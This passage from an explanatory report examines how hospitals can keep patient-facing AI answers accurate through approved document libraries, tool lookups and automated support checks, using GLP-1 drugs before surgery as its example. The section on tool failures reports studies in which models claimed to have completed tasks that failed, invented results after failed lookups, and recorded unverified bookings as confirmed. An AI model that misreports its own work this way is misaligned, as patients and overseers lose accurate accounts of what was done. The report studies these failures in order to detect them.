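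Microsoft recommends that customers always turn the fallback on because it lets the service answer more questions. The CDC is a respectable source, but under a strict reading of "approved source" the fallback is a weakness, because nobody at the hospital has cleared the CDC's pages for its patients or will notice when a page changes. Microsoft accepts no liability for the content and makes the customer solely responsible for using it. A cautious hospital could leave the fallback on for general questions, such as the symptoms of diabetes, and turn it off for questions about preparing for surgery, where the hospital's own protocol matters most.

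Microsoft had healthcare professionals ask the service questions, and reports that it rarely gave ungrounded information when using the built-in sources, but gives no figure. Microsoft warns that results can vary a great deal with a hospital's own documents, and tells customers to test those results themselves.

### Hartford HealthCare's PatientGPT

Hartford HealthCare, a health system in Connecticut, built its assistant, PatientGPT, around the patient's record. It introduced the assistant in March 2026 with K Health, a company it partly owns. According to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026), the assistant explains laboratory results, uses the record to answer questions about the patient's health, flags possible drug interactions and helps to arrange appointments. Padmanabhan Premkumar, who heads Hartford's medical group, says that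 the answer to a question about diet, for example, should depend on whether the patient has diabetes or high blood pressure (Cheney, *Is Patient-Facing AI a Trusted Source of Information for Patients?*, 2026).

*Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role in patients' health* (Palmer, 2026) describes PatientGPT, a chatbot with two modes. For general questions, it draws on a large knowledge base and sometimes adds facts about the patient. For example, when a patient asks about gut pain on the weight-loss drug Mounjaro, it mentions their prescription. When patients describe their own symptoms, which happened about a third of the time in early testing, it switches to an intake mode that also uses fixed clinical flowcharts. It then directs them to a suitable service, and if they need urgent or emergency care, it stops answering questions.

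Access to the record would help the patient with the semaglutide question, because the assistant could see the drug listed and perhaps the date of her last dose increase. It would help less if another clinic prescribed the drug, since records vary in how much outside information they include.

Less is public about the library. In its announcement, Hartford HealthCare (2026) describes separate review agents that compare answers with "pre-loaded clinical guidance", but it does not say which documents these are, who approves them or how often they are updated. Outsiders cannot tell how closely PatientGPT follows the approved-source model, or how soon a change such as the 2024 GLP-1 guidance would reach patients.

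The published tests do not settle this either. Palmer reports that an early exercise where testers tried to provoke errors found failures in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios. The failures included underestimating urgent symptoms and inventing clinical context, so access to the record did not eliminate unsupported claims. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher quoted in the article, considers such a rate normal for this kind of test, but the figure is hard to interpret because the study did not specify the scenarios. A later pilot of 400 real conversations revealed no apparent safety problems. Even if those conversations had none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 130. That possibility matters because Hartford expects to have invited more than a million adults by the end of 2026, according to HealthTech's *Moving Toward a More Seamless Patient Experience With AI* (2026). An AI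 agent reviews every conversation, and clinicians review about 20 a day.

### From citations to quotations

Showing sources is only useful if they support the answer. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reports an early test in which researchers asked five models 1,200 medical questions and checked each statement against its cited sources. Four of the models often invented web addresses. GPT-4 with web search did not, but about 30% of its statements lacked support from the sources it cited, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. It did worst on questions from a Reddit forum, where people ask in their own words, and only 30% of those answers were fully supported.

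In one case, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for an older type of defibrillator but cited a source that covered only the newer type, which uses less energy. In another, the source stated the opposite of the claim. These results are nearly three years old and come from searches of the open web, so they are a poor guide to how a current model would perform with a library of approved sources. They do show that retrieval can stop a model from inventing references without stopping it from making claims its sources don't support.

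A stricter design requires the model to attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. A simple program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the document, and a reader can compare it with the claim without opening the document. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on this task with their 222 questions. After the program had checked the quotations, an automated judge decided whether they supported every part of the claim. The judge saw only the question, the claim and its quotations.

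The table gives results for five of the models as shares of all their claims. For the third column, the researchers changed one instruction to ask for a quotation that supports every point of the claim rather than a short quotation. The last column uses the original instruction and also counts claims for which the judge found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Same, after the changed instruction | Supported by the quotation or by other text the model read |
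|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% | 38.6% |

In most cases, the quotation Claude Opus 5 gave supported part of the claim and the rest was elsewhere in the text, so its low figure does not mean that it made up most of its claims. For example, it advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy and quoted a sentence that gave the dose and the reason but not the starting time. Claude Haiku 4.5 often left out quotations or altered their wording. The judge did not look for further evidence for claims without a genuine quotation, so Haiku's last figure understates how many of its claims the text supported.

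Some of the other shortfalls are more worrying for patients. The researchers found that Claude Opus 5 made recommendations stronger than their sources did in 40 claims and applied them to more people than the sources did in 9. Strengthening a recommendation is also the mistake in the orthopaedic paper, which turned the ASA's "consider" into a strong recommendation. An attentive reader may notice this kind of mistake if the claim has a quotation beside it.

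The exact percentages depend on which judge is used. The first judge's ratings closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases, but a different judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter. Among GPT-5.4's claims with a genuine quotation, Grok 4.3 rated 64% as fully supported, compared with 77% for the first judge. The study also did not grade the medical advice, so its ranking of models by how well they quote does not show which gives better advice.

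The design is also limited for patients because its questions imitated those of nurses and other staff, and its quotations came from professional guidelines. Few patients can judge whether a sentence about delayed gastric emptying supports the advice they have received. A library of plain-language handouts, like AIVA's, would make the quotations easier to read, but a risk factor can get lost in the rewriting.

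### When the library is at fault

If the library has no relevant passage, the search will still return the nearest ones unless a relevance threshold stops it. For a question about semaglutide before a colonoscopy, it might return passages about fasting before surgery, and the model may fill the gap from memory. In Zhang and colleagues' best practical setup, the search missed the right section for about one question in twelve, even though the library contained it. When the library doesn't cover a question, the model should refuse to answer, and the hospital should log the refusal so that a document owner can see which patient questions the library can't answer.

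Sometimes the passage is correct but applies to other patients. In 2023, the ASA advised skipping daily GLP-1 drugs on the day of the procedure. If the search finds that advice for a patient on a weekly drug, the model can quote it accurately and still mislead her. Labeling each passage by drug, dosing schedule, age group and type of procedure lets the software exclude some of these mismatches, if it knows the same facts about the patient.

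An expired document is harder to catch because a genuine quotation from it can fully support a stale claim. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their measure. Deleting the document from the hospital's website may not help, since the index can keep a copy until somebody rebuilds the index.

The library often contains both the old and new versions. The model may then choose one or blend them, for instance by telling the patient that she can continue the drug but should stop it a week before. Zhang and colleagues' library, for example, holds a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease beside newer ones on blood pressure (2025) and cholesterol (2026), two subjects that any prevention guideline has to address. The models receive each guideline's name, but their instructions contain no rule for choosing between two that differ. Microsoft advises customers with several collections of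 documents to index them separately, which gives them more control over overlaps but does not determine which version is current. Removing the old version is safer than relying on the model to choose the new one, since models sometimes keep to old guidance even when given the new text, as a later section describes.

Past replies to patients are a less obvious source of old advice. A service that drafts replies could search earlier messages for similar questions and use the answers as examples. Their tone suits patients and a clinician approved each one, but only for one person on one day. A surgeon's message from early 2024 telling a patient to skip her injection for a week was reasonable then. After October 2024 it was out of date, but nothing in its wording shows this. If clinicians accept drafts based on it, the old advice goes out in new messages, which later searches may rank higher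 because they are recent. A hospital can avoid this by using past replies only as models of tone, or by linking each reply to the guidance behind it and withdrawing both together. NeuroBot's nurse-written answers would need the same link.

### A record for every document

Each document needs a software-readable record of at least its owner, version, effective date, next review date and the document it replaces. It is also useful to record which guidance the document is based on and which patients it covers. The table shows how a hospital might record two versions of a handout called "GLP-1 drugs before your operation". The owner and dates are invented.

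| Entry | Old handout | Current handout |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Lead anaesthetist, preoperative clinic | Lead anaesthetist, preoperative clinic |
| Version | 1 | 2 |
| Takes effect | 1 August 2023 | 2 January 2025 |
| Next review | 1 August 2025 | 2 January 2027, or sooner if the guidance changes |
| Replaces | Nothing | Version 1 |
| Rests on | ASA guidance, June 2023 | Joint guidance of five societies, October 2024 |
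| Covers | Adults on GLP-1 drugs having planned surgery | Adults on GLP-1 drugs having planned surgery |

With these entries, the software can limit the search to documents that have taken effect and have not been replaced. From 2 January 2025 it would exclude version 1, however closely its wording matched the patient's question. The hospital can use the entry for the underlying guidance to find every other text that needs the same change, such as a translated leaflet, a nurse's standard answer or an instruction sheet from the weight-loss clinic. If the service also stores which version it used for each answer, staff can find patients who received the old advice, as a later section describes.

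Review dates alone do not keep approved sources current. In the example, version 1 was not due for review until August 2025, ten months after the societies changed their advice, so a hospital that relied on the review date would have given stale answers for all that time. Even this fairly prompt hospital kept the old handout as an approved source for about two months after the new guidance appeared. Someone has to watch for changes in the relevant societies' guidance and be able to suspend a document at once. Until a replacement is approved, the assistant can tell the patient that the advice is under review and refer her to the preoperative clinic.

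When a document misses its review date, withdrawing it automatically protects patients from old advice but may remove correct advice just because its owner was on holiday. A sensible compromise is to withdraw high-risk documents, such as those on stopping medicines, and only alert the owners of low-risk ones, such as those on parking or visiting hours. A small group of physicians can maintain AIVA's 20 topics, but a library that covers everything a health system's patients ask about needs many owners with time set aside for upkeep. This may be the strongest practical objection to the approach.

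### When authorities disagree

A good record shows which version of an organization's guidance is current, but not which organization to follow when they disagree, as the American and European organizations do about weekly GLP-1 drugs.

If nobody at the hospital decides which sources to approve, the defaults set by the software vendor apply. Microsoft, for example, has already chosen the authorities for its fallback. ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's version for institutions, draws on millions of studies, guidelines and public health guidance, and can also use a hospital's approved policies (AJMC, 2026). It shows the publication dates of the articles it cites, which helps clinicians spot old ones. Any service that combines outside literature with local policy still needs a rule for when they conflict.

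The hospital department that will carry out the surgery should decide which guidance an assistant gives patients on preparing for it. The anaesthetist will follow the department's protocol, and a patient who has followed another body's advice may have her operation postponed. However, a department can be slow or mistaken, and an assistant confined to its documents will repeat its mistakes to every patient. That is a reason to record why the department chose one authority over another, and to have someone outside the department review the choice.

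Patients will also come across the other advice, from a search engine or a relative. The assistant can prepare them by stating in one sentence which guidance the hospital follows and that other hospitals may give different instructions. No hospital has chosen the guidance for a general chatbot, so the chatbot should ask where the operation will take place or refer the patient to her surgical team.

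A rule to prefer the newest document would not work. The European guideline dates from 2025 and the US joint guidance from October 2024, so under this rule an assistant in Chicago would follow the European guideline and tell patients to stop their injections.

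## The view that changing facts should come from tools

A library of approved documents can contain a hospital's advice about GLP-1 drugs before surgery, but not the date of a patient's operation or the dose she takes. Those facts are specific to her and can change on any day. People who favour tools argue that a model should never recall or guess such facts, but should look them up or have a program compute them when the patient asks.

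The argument covers much of what patients want to know, such as appointment times, medication lists, test results, insurance coverage, product recalls and doses. Better training does not help, because no training text contains next week's operating schedule. Most of these facts are also already recorded elsewhere. The surgical office keeps the schedule and the pharmacy keeps its records, so a service that reads them directly has no second copy to maintain. A dose that depends on weight or kidney function may not exist anywhere until a program calculates it.

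### From a question to a sentence

A developer first declares the functions that the model may use. Each declaration gives the function's name, what it does and what information it needs. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) describes CareConnect, an appointment assistant with functions that find free appointments, book and cancel appointments, and list the patient's existing ones. The booking function checks the provider and the slot before reserving, and the cancelling function prompts for explicit confirmation.

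The model receives these declarations along with the patient's message. If a function looks useful, the model writes the function's name and fills in the details, called arguments. The surrounding software checks the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then makes another call or writes its reply.

Suppose the patient asks about her semaglutide on 9 March 2026. The values below are invented.

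| Function | Arguments from the model | Returned value | Sentence in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find next operation | None | Knee replacement, 23 March 2026; read on 9 March at 10:02 | "Your knee replacement is on 23 March." |
| List medicines | Drug group: GLP-1 | Semaglutide 1 mg once a week, up from 0.5 mg on 2 March; read on 9 March at 10:02 | "Your record shows that your dose went up to 1 mg on 2 March." |
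| Count days | 2 March, 23 March | 21 days | "That is three weeks before your operation." |

The software takes the patient's identity from her login, so the model cannot get it wrong. The second sentence begins with "your record shows" because the record lists what a doctor prescribed, and she may not have started the new dose. The advice still comes from the hospital's handout. The joint 2024 guidance lists a recent dose increase as a risk factor, so the assistant should ask about stomach symptoms and send her to her surgical team.

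If the service stores each tool call with its result and time, the log is evidence for the claims in the reply. A simple program can confirm that "23 March" matches the returned date, without an automated judge. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes hallucinations, which testers judge against the input or knowledge of the world, from a model's false claims about its own work, which they can check against its tool records. If the surgeon later moves the operation to 30 March, staff can see from the log that the assistant gave the right date at the time, so the answer was stale, not unsupported.

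### Experiments with calculators and drug databases

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 55 medical calculators, such as those for kidney function and steroid doses, on 1,100 patient notes. A large model, GPT-5.5, looked up each calculator's published rules and turned them into a short program. It tried the program on eight examples and had up to four rounds to repair it. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then picked out the inputs from each note, and the program did the arithmetic.

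With this system, 86.73% of the final answers were correct, compared with 69.46% for the same small model trained on the task but working without tools. Part of the gain probably comes from access to the rules rather than the arithmetic, because a larger model in another study scored 82% when testers only gave it the rules to read.

In 80 of the 146 remaining errors, the small model had extracted a wrong input. For example, it did not infer high cholesterol from a patient's use of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and so scored the patient's cardiac risk as 4 instead of 5. In the other 66, the inputs were right but the final answer was wrong, usually because of a fault in the program or in how it rounded or formatted the result. One program searched for the word "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found it inside the longer word, and converted the dose for the wrong steroid, giving 4.89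 mg of dexamethasone instead of 6.03 mg. A mistake like this affects every patient until someone corrects the program, which only has to be done once.

A hospital can avoid many such mistakes by using calculators that people have already verified. In *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot verified calculators. It answered 86.4% of full-sentence questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for an ordinary model without the calculators, and calculation errors fell from 16.8% to zero. The chatbot still got about one question in seven wrong for other reasons.

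Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, ran a comparable experiment with drug databases. They took 3,772 questions from sources such as FDA labels and side-effect reports, and had a model word each question so that one database record was the answer. Two automated judges gave each correct reply one point and each partly correct reply half a point. GPT-5-mini averaged 0.268 by itself. With DrugClaw, a system that queries the databases, it averaged 0.656 or 0.685, depending on the version.

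That comparison overstates the benefit of the tools in two ways. First, the test was built from database records, so it favours a system that can read them. Second, the scores leave out replies for which the main judge gave no readable verdict. These were 30% of replies for one version of DrugClaw and 47% for the other. If all of them counted as wrong, the two versions would score about 0.46 and 0.36, which is still better than the model alone but much less impressive.

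Access to databases alone is not enough, either. ToolUniverse, another tool system running on the same model, scored only 0.146 and refused 88% of the questions. DrugClaw refused 41% to 48%, but more than nine in ten of the refusals the judge could mark were correct because the database held no data. For the other systems, at most 5% of such refusals were correct for that reason. A patient who is told "there is no record of this" is much better served if that is true than if the search failed.

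### An audit against regulators' data

A tool can also check an answer after the model has drafted it. In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) built such a system for drugs that regulators have withdrawn, a clear case of stale knowledge. A single model answers the medical question, extracts the drug and the condition from its answer, and then checks the drug against current regulatory information. If it finds a ban or withdrawal, it has to choose again, up to three times, and it refuses if no safe option is left. The paper describes the live source in one place as a web search for FDA and National Institutes of Health material and in another as DrugBank, a curated drug database.

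The researchers wrote 103 multiple-choice questions in which the textbook answer was a drug that regulators had since withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. Five open models recommended such drugs in 90% to 99% of cases without the audit and in 36% to 41% with it, an average drop of 58 percentage points.

This is a large improvement, but the auditor still missed more than a third of the unsafe recommendations. Between 14% and 26% of the steps in the audit did not work properly, which may explain some of the misses. The test also cannot measure how often the auditor would block a suitable drug, because every textbook answer was one it was supposed to reject. That matters for drugs with boxed warnings, which doctors still prescribe. Semaglutide's US label has long carried one about thyroid tumours, so an auditor that treated every boxed warning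 as a ban would reject the drug in the example.

Osama and colleagues also tried a few of these questions on commercial models with web browsing. GPT-5.3 found that the painkiller rofecoxib had been off the market for years but still gave it as the answer. The multiple-choice format may have encouraged this, because the task in an exam is to pick the option that fits, not to recommend what a patient should take today.

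### How tool calls fail

Tools introduce their own ways of going wrong. Most leave a trace that software can look for.

| Failure | In the example | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| No call | The model gives an operation date without looking it up | The reply contains a date, but the log contains no lookup |
| Wrong patient or unit | The call fetches another patient's medicines, or the model confuses millilitres with milligrams | The patient number differs from the login, or the value has no unit or is outside the normal range |
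| Failed call, invented result | The medication record does not respond, and the reply names a dose anyway | An error or unusable result comes just before a definite value |
| Cached data | The reply gives a date that the surgeon's office changed this morning | The value's time stamp is older than the service allows |
| Correct value, wrong explanation | The reply calls a dose "stable" although it went up last week | The call succeeded, but the sentence does not follow from the result |
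| Action that never happened | The reply tells her that the surgical team has her message | Neither the log nor the team's inbox contains the message |

Models often don't call the tools they have. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models 118 clinical tasks that required calculations, along with a patient database, web search and a tool for running code. GPT-5 ran code an average of 0.06 times per task. Claude Opus 4.5 ran it almost four times per task and had the best calculation score, although that was only 33.92%. These models are about a year old, but a service can guard against skipped calls with any model by refusing to send a date or dose that has no matching tool call.

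The surrounding software can cause the same failure. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined wrong answers in which commercial models had made no tool call. In 462 of 469 cases, the model wrote a tool request and its final answer together, and the software accepted the answer before running the request. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with the model's built-in calling format.

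A wrong identifier is dangerous because the lookup can return an empty result, which the model may report as good news. In a factory example from *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a model invented a machine name, received an empty result and reported that the machine had no faults. In a test of 72 calls with free-text fields, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. A system can remove most of this risk by taking the patient's identity from the login and offering fixed lists for other fields.

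Even a search of the right patient's record may come back empty because it looked in the wrong place. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), a test on hospital records, includes a case where a model counted no prescriptions for the stomach drug famotidine when there was one, because the record stored the drug's name in a different field. An assistant that misses semaglutide in this way might tell the patient that the GLP-1 advice does not apply to her.

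How a tool reports a failed call strongly affects whether a model invents a result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with tool calls that all returned something unusable. Across 688 questions, the model gave an unsupported value or a false reason for not answering in 14.10% of cases. It never did so when the tool reported an error, but it did in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported "ok" with the value blacked out, and in 18.6% when the data were out of date or missing. Hospital software should therefore turn every unusable result into an explicit error before passing it to the model.

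Sethi and colleagues also had the model write a line before each answer marking the lookup OK or FAILED. This reduced the overall rate to 0.87%, and a simple program can read the line and hold back any reply marked FAILED. Because every lookup in the test failed, the experiment does not show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result.

Outdated cached data can pass all these checks because the call succeeds and the value was once correct. The lookup time is not enough to catch this, so the service also needs to know when the source system last confirmed the value, and needs a maximum age for each kind of fact. An operation date confirmed an hour ago may be too old to use, while a blood group confirmed years ago can still be acceptable.

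A wrong explanation is harder to detect because the log shows no error. A program can compare two dates, but it cannot easily tell whether "stable" is a fair description of a dose that rose a week ago. The next section covers the kind of support check needed to detect this failure.

When a task fails, language models often claim to have done things they didn't do. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The settings also differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that patients should be able to see a booking for themselves.

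A false claim can also spread to other records. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model that added two flights to a user's calendar as confirmed without ever verifying the booking. Any later lookup in that calendar would return the mistake as fact.

The remedy is to check the system where the action should have taken effect. Hippocratic AI, a company whose models phone patients, has a checker that queries the scheduling system during the call and corrects any mismatch. The company's own report, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), gives a booking error rate of 13.7% for the main model alone and 0.1% for the full system. The full system has many components besides this checker.

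### What a lookup cannot decide

Sceptics object that most patient questions need judgment that a lookup cannot provide. The appointment system can give the date of the operation, but it cannot decide whether this patient should pause her injections. Using a tool can even make a poor decision look competent. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary assistants that both make technically correct bookings for the same patient. One books without asking how serious the symptoms are, while the other asks first, notices a possible drug interaction and arranges an urgent video visit.

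Their experiment supports the objection. The researchers, who work at Amazon, ran ten models through 1,200 conversations with simulated patients and gave them 15 tools for tasks such as booking and prescriptions. The weakest models often claimed to have taken actions they had not taken. The best models failed on safety or on carrying out tasks in only 1% to 3% of cases, and some of these failures occurred because the models relied on tool results without checking them. Judging urgency was much harder, with pass rates from 32% to 88%, and models often handled a request as paperwork without asking about symptoms.

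Defenders of tools reply that lookups leave less to judgment. A complete record can supply four of the five risk factors in the joint guidance, all except the patient's current symptoms. The surgical team must still weigh the factors, but it can start from facts, and the assistant can ask the patient one question instead of five.

This reply is convincing for the example, but it depends on a clear boundary between facts and judgment. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the extraction errors were concentrated in calculators whose inputs need clinical interpretation, such as whether a patient's history counts as suspicious. Tools also help less when the guidance itself changes, since search tools make only a small difference on questions about revised guidelines, as a later section describes.

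Hospitals can build some of the judgment into the tools. Hippocratic AI's software can require certain conditions to be met before it carries out an action. A booking function could likewise require answers to questions about severity before it reserves a routine appointment, which would prevent the silent omission in the Amazon example. But if the patient in that example answers that she has been "a bit sick" since her last injection, someone still has to work out what she means.

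## The view that every answer should be checked before it is sent

People who want every answer checked expect some errors to remain even when the model is well trained and has a good library and good tools. Such a model still guesses sometimes, and it can look up correct information but report it misleadingly. Whatever the cause, the error appears in the written answer, which the service can hold until a person or a program has checked it.

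Supporters disagree about whether software or a clinician should do the checking. The best argument for software is that checking a reply is easier than writing one, because it only requires determining whether a source passage supports each statement, not working out what matters to the patient. Software can also check every answer at any hour, which no staff could do for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Others want a clinician to approve each message, because a clinician is accountable for the advice and may know things about the patient that are not available to the software. A hospital can use both, with software flagging doubtful claims in a draft before a nurse or doctor reads it.

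### How a support check works

The software first splits the reply into claims. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of how to evaluate medical AI, includes instructions for a model that does this. The model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and writes down each checkable statement separately. It rewords each statement to make sense alone and also copies the original wording, which would let a service find and correct that wording later.

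Splitting a reply too finely causes errors. If the software cuts "you can continue semaglutide unless you have stomach symptoms" at "unless", it creates an unconditional permission that the reply never gave. *MedSNIP* (2026) therefore has the model consider whether a reader could medically verify each piece on its own, and merge the pieces if not. The instructions in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) also require the split to preserve dates, quantities and negations.

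The next step is to find evidence for each claim. *When Rubrics Fail* checks only general medical claims against sources and leaves out claims about the individual case. A hospital should check both, comparing medical claims with its library and claims about the patient with the patient's record and the tool log. It should also run a new search for each claim, because the passages the model used to write the reply may not include one that contradicts the claim. The patient's message does not count as evidence, and in one of their checks, Zhang and colleagues told the judge to treat the question only as context. Otherwise, if a patient wrote "I know I have to stop a week before" and was wrong, her message would count as support for the same mistake in the reply.

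An automated judge then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) adds the label "ambiguous" for claims that some passages support and others contradict, which helps catch stale answers. If a library holds both versions of the GLP-1 handout, the judge will find passages for and against a one-week pause, and the service can alert the document's owner. But if the library holds only the old version, the judge will label the stale claim as supported.

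Finally, the service weighs the failed claims by the harm they could do, then sends the reply, has the model rewrite it, blocks it or passes the question to a person. *MedAstra* (2026), which describes a system for answering spoken medical questions, grades an answer as "unsafe" if it adds personal advice on diagnosis, urgency or treatment beyond its evidence. The judge considers support only if that label does not apply.

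### One answer scored by hand

The simplest summary of a support check is the share of claims that passed:

support share = number of supported claims / number of all claims

Suppose the hospital's assistant writes the following reply to the patient due for a knee replacement. The reply, the handout's contents and the weights are invented.

"Your knee replacement is on 23 March. You take semaglutide once a week, and your dose went up to 1 mg on 2 March. Semaglutide makes your stomach empty more slowly, and food left there can enter your lungs under anaesthesia. Many patients can keep taking it before surgery, but a recent dose increase raises the risk. The clinic may ask you to follow a liquid diet the day before. Nausea is common after a dose increase, so you don't need to report it."

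| Claim | Evidence | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operation is on 23 March | Appointment system | Supported | 1 |
| She takes semaglutide once a week | Medication record | Supported | 1 |
| Her dose went up to 1 mg on 2 March | Medication record | Supported | 1 |
| Semaglutide slows stomach emptying | Current handout | Supported | 1 |
| Food in the stomach can enter the lungs under anaesthesia | Current handout | Supported | 1 |
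| Many patients can keep taking it | Current handout | Supported | 3 |
| A recent dose increase raises the risk | Current handout | Supported | 3 |
| The clinic may ask for a liquid diet | Current handout | Supported | 3 |
| Nausea is common after a dose increase | None in the library | Not found | 1 |
| She doesn't need to report nausea | Handout tells patients to report it | Contradicted | 10 |

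Eight of the ten claims pass, so the support share is 80%. But the last claim could lead her to arrive for surgery with a full stomach and a symptom the team doesn't know about. Adding ten correct facts about parking and visiting hours would raise the share to 90% without making the advice any less dangerous.

Weighting the claims helps, and dividing the weight of the supported claims by the total weight gives 14/25, or 56%. Adding the ten facts about parking, at a weight of 1 each, would still raise this to 24/35, or 69%. Any average lets good claims make up for a bad one, so a service also needs a rule that stops the reply if any high-weight claim is contradicted.

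*EvoTrustRAG* goes further and counts an answer as a failure if even one claim is contradicted or not found. This rule is probably too strict for patients, because it would block a reply for saying that nausea is common, which is true and harmless by itself. It would be better here to remove both statements about nausea, have the assistant ask whether she has felt sick, and check the new version.

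Scores of this kind don't measure what a reply leaves out. A reply with only the first six claims would score 100%, even though it omits the warning about her dose. To catch such omissions, the service needs a list of points that any answer on the subject must contain, and the document's owner is the obvious person to write it.

### Weighing errors by harm

The weights in the table are guesses, and researchers have not settled on a better way to set them. Doshi proposed one in February 2026. As an earlier section described, it scores risky wording, not claims:

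risk score = sum of the weights of the risky phrases present / (1 + log(1 + length of the reply))

Doshi set the weights by hand for individual phrases within each category. A phrase that discourages someone from seeking care weighs more than a general mention of urgency, and a change of dose weighs more than the name of a drug. A second measure compares the reply's meaning with the question's to find risky advice that has little to do with what the patient asked.

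In a test with 200 invented patient questions, the largest of three related models gave treatment instructions in 31% of its replies, compared with 2.5% for the middle-sized one. These were small, old models, and the scores rose substantially when the prompt invited advice on managing a condition. Doshi intends the score for comparing models, not for deciding which replies to send. The score would also do little to detect stale advice, because "Stop your injection a week before surgery" would get the same risk score in 2023 and in 2026 and is highly relevant to the question in both years.

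A checklist can cover more than risky wording, but its total can hide a serious error, as the support share can. *RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 29 yes-or-no questions to judge replies to people who care for relatives with dementia. A reply's score is the share of questions that flag a risk. One of the paper's examples of bad information is that a medicine can be stopped suddenly without harm. If only one question flagged that advice, the reply would score 1/29, or about 0.03, where 0 is best. The checklist also groups outdated information with false, misleading and unsupported information, so a high score in that category does not show that an old document caused the error.

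*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) classifies stale content separately. Its 14 categories include one for replies that keep the old guidance and another for replies that mix old and new. "Stop it a week before" would belong in the first, and "you can continue, but stop it a week before" in the second. An answer that gave the permission without the risk factors would count as missing a critical qualifier. These categories can help find the cause of an error. A mixed answer may mean that the library holds two versions of the guidance, and a missing qualifier may mean that the software cut a passage in the wrong place.

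A judge can recognise a stale answer in this way only if it has both the old and new guidance. This comparison is impossible if the hospital deletes replaced documents. The hospital could instead keep them in a separate index that the judge can search but the answering model cannot. The judge could then label a claim as stale, rather than merely unsupported, if it matches version 1 of the handout but not version 2.

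### Checks that need no source

A general chatbot often has no approved library to check its answers against, so some methods look for signs of guessing in the answers themselves. The best known is semantic entropy, which dates from 2023. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published by Oxford researchers in *Nature* in 2024, built on it. The method relies on a model's tendency to answer differently each time when it is guessing. Asked twice what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model may name the right variant of a protein the first time and a wrong one the second.

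The software puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the sampling. It then groups the answers by meaning, placing two together if each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups. Grouping answers by meaning matters because models vary their wording. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), Mistral Large worded a diagnosis in three ways, so the entropy of the exact wordings was 1.145 bits. The entropy of the clinical categories was zero because all three wordings belonged to the same category.

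Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested the method on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o answered each question 15 times, and the researchers discarded questions with an entropy above 0.3 (base-10 logarithms). Accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. These figures imply that the filter removed about 262 of 341 wrong answers and 110 of 365 right ones. Accuracy for the newer GPT-4.1 rose less, from 54.8% to 63.8%, but the filter kept 499 questions.

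That is a real gain for a check that needs no reference material, but the method cannot detect a stale answer that the model gives consistently. The table applies the same formula and threshold to three invented sets of 15 answers about semaglutide before surgery.

| Sampled answers | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 say stop for one week, 4 say continue, 2 say stop for two weeks | 0.40 | Held back |
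| 15 say stop for one week | 0 | Sent |
| 15 say continue unless at raised risk | 0 | Sent |

The stale answer and the current one get the same perfect score. A model with a cutoff in early 2024 may repeat the old US advice every time, while one trained later may give either version, so the check could flag the more current model and pass the outdated one. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that confident explanations make outdated recommendations harder to detect, because the explanations cite evidence that was valid under the earlier standard.

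The Oxford researchers aimed the method at arbitrary errors and set aside cases where a model has learned something false. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," co-author Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024). *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) confirmed this limit by testing the method on common misconceptions. The method separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

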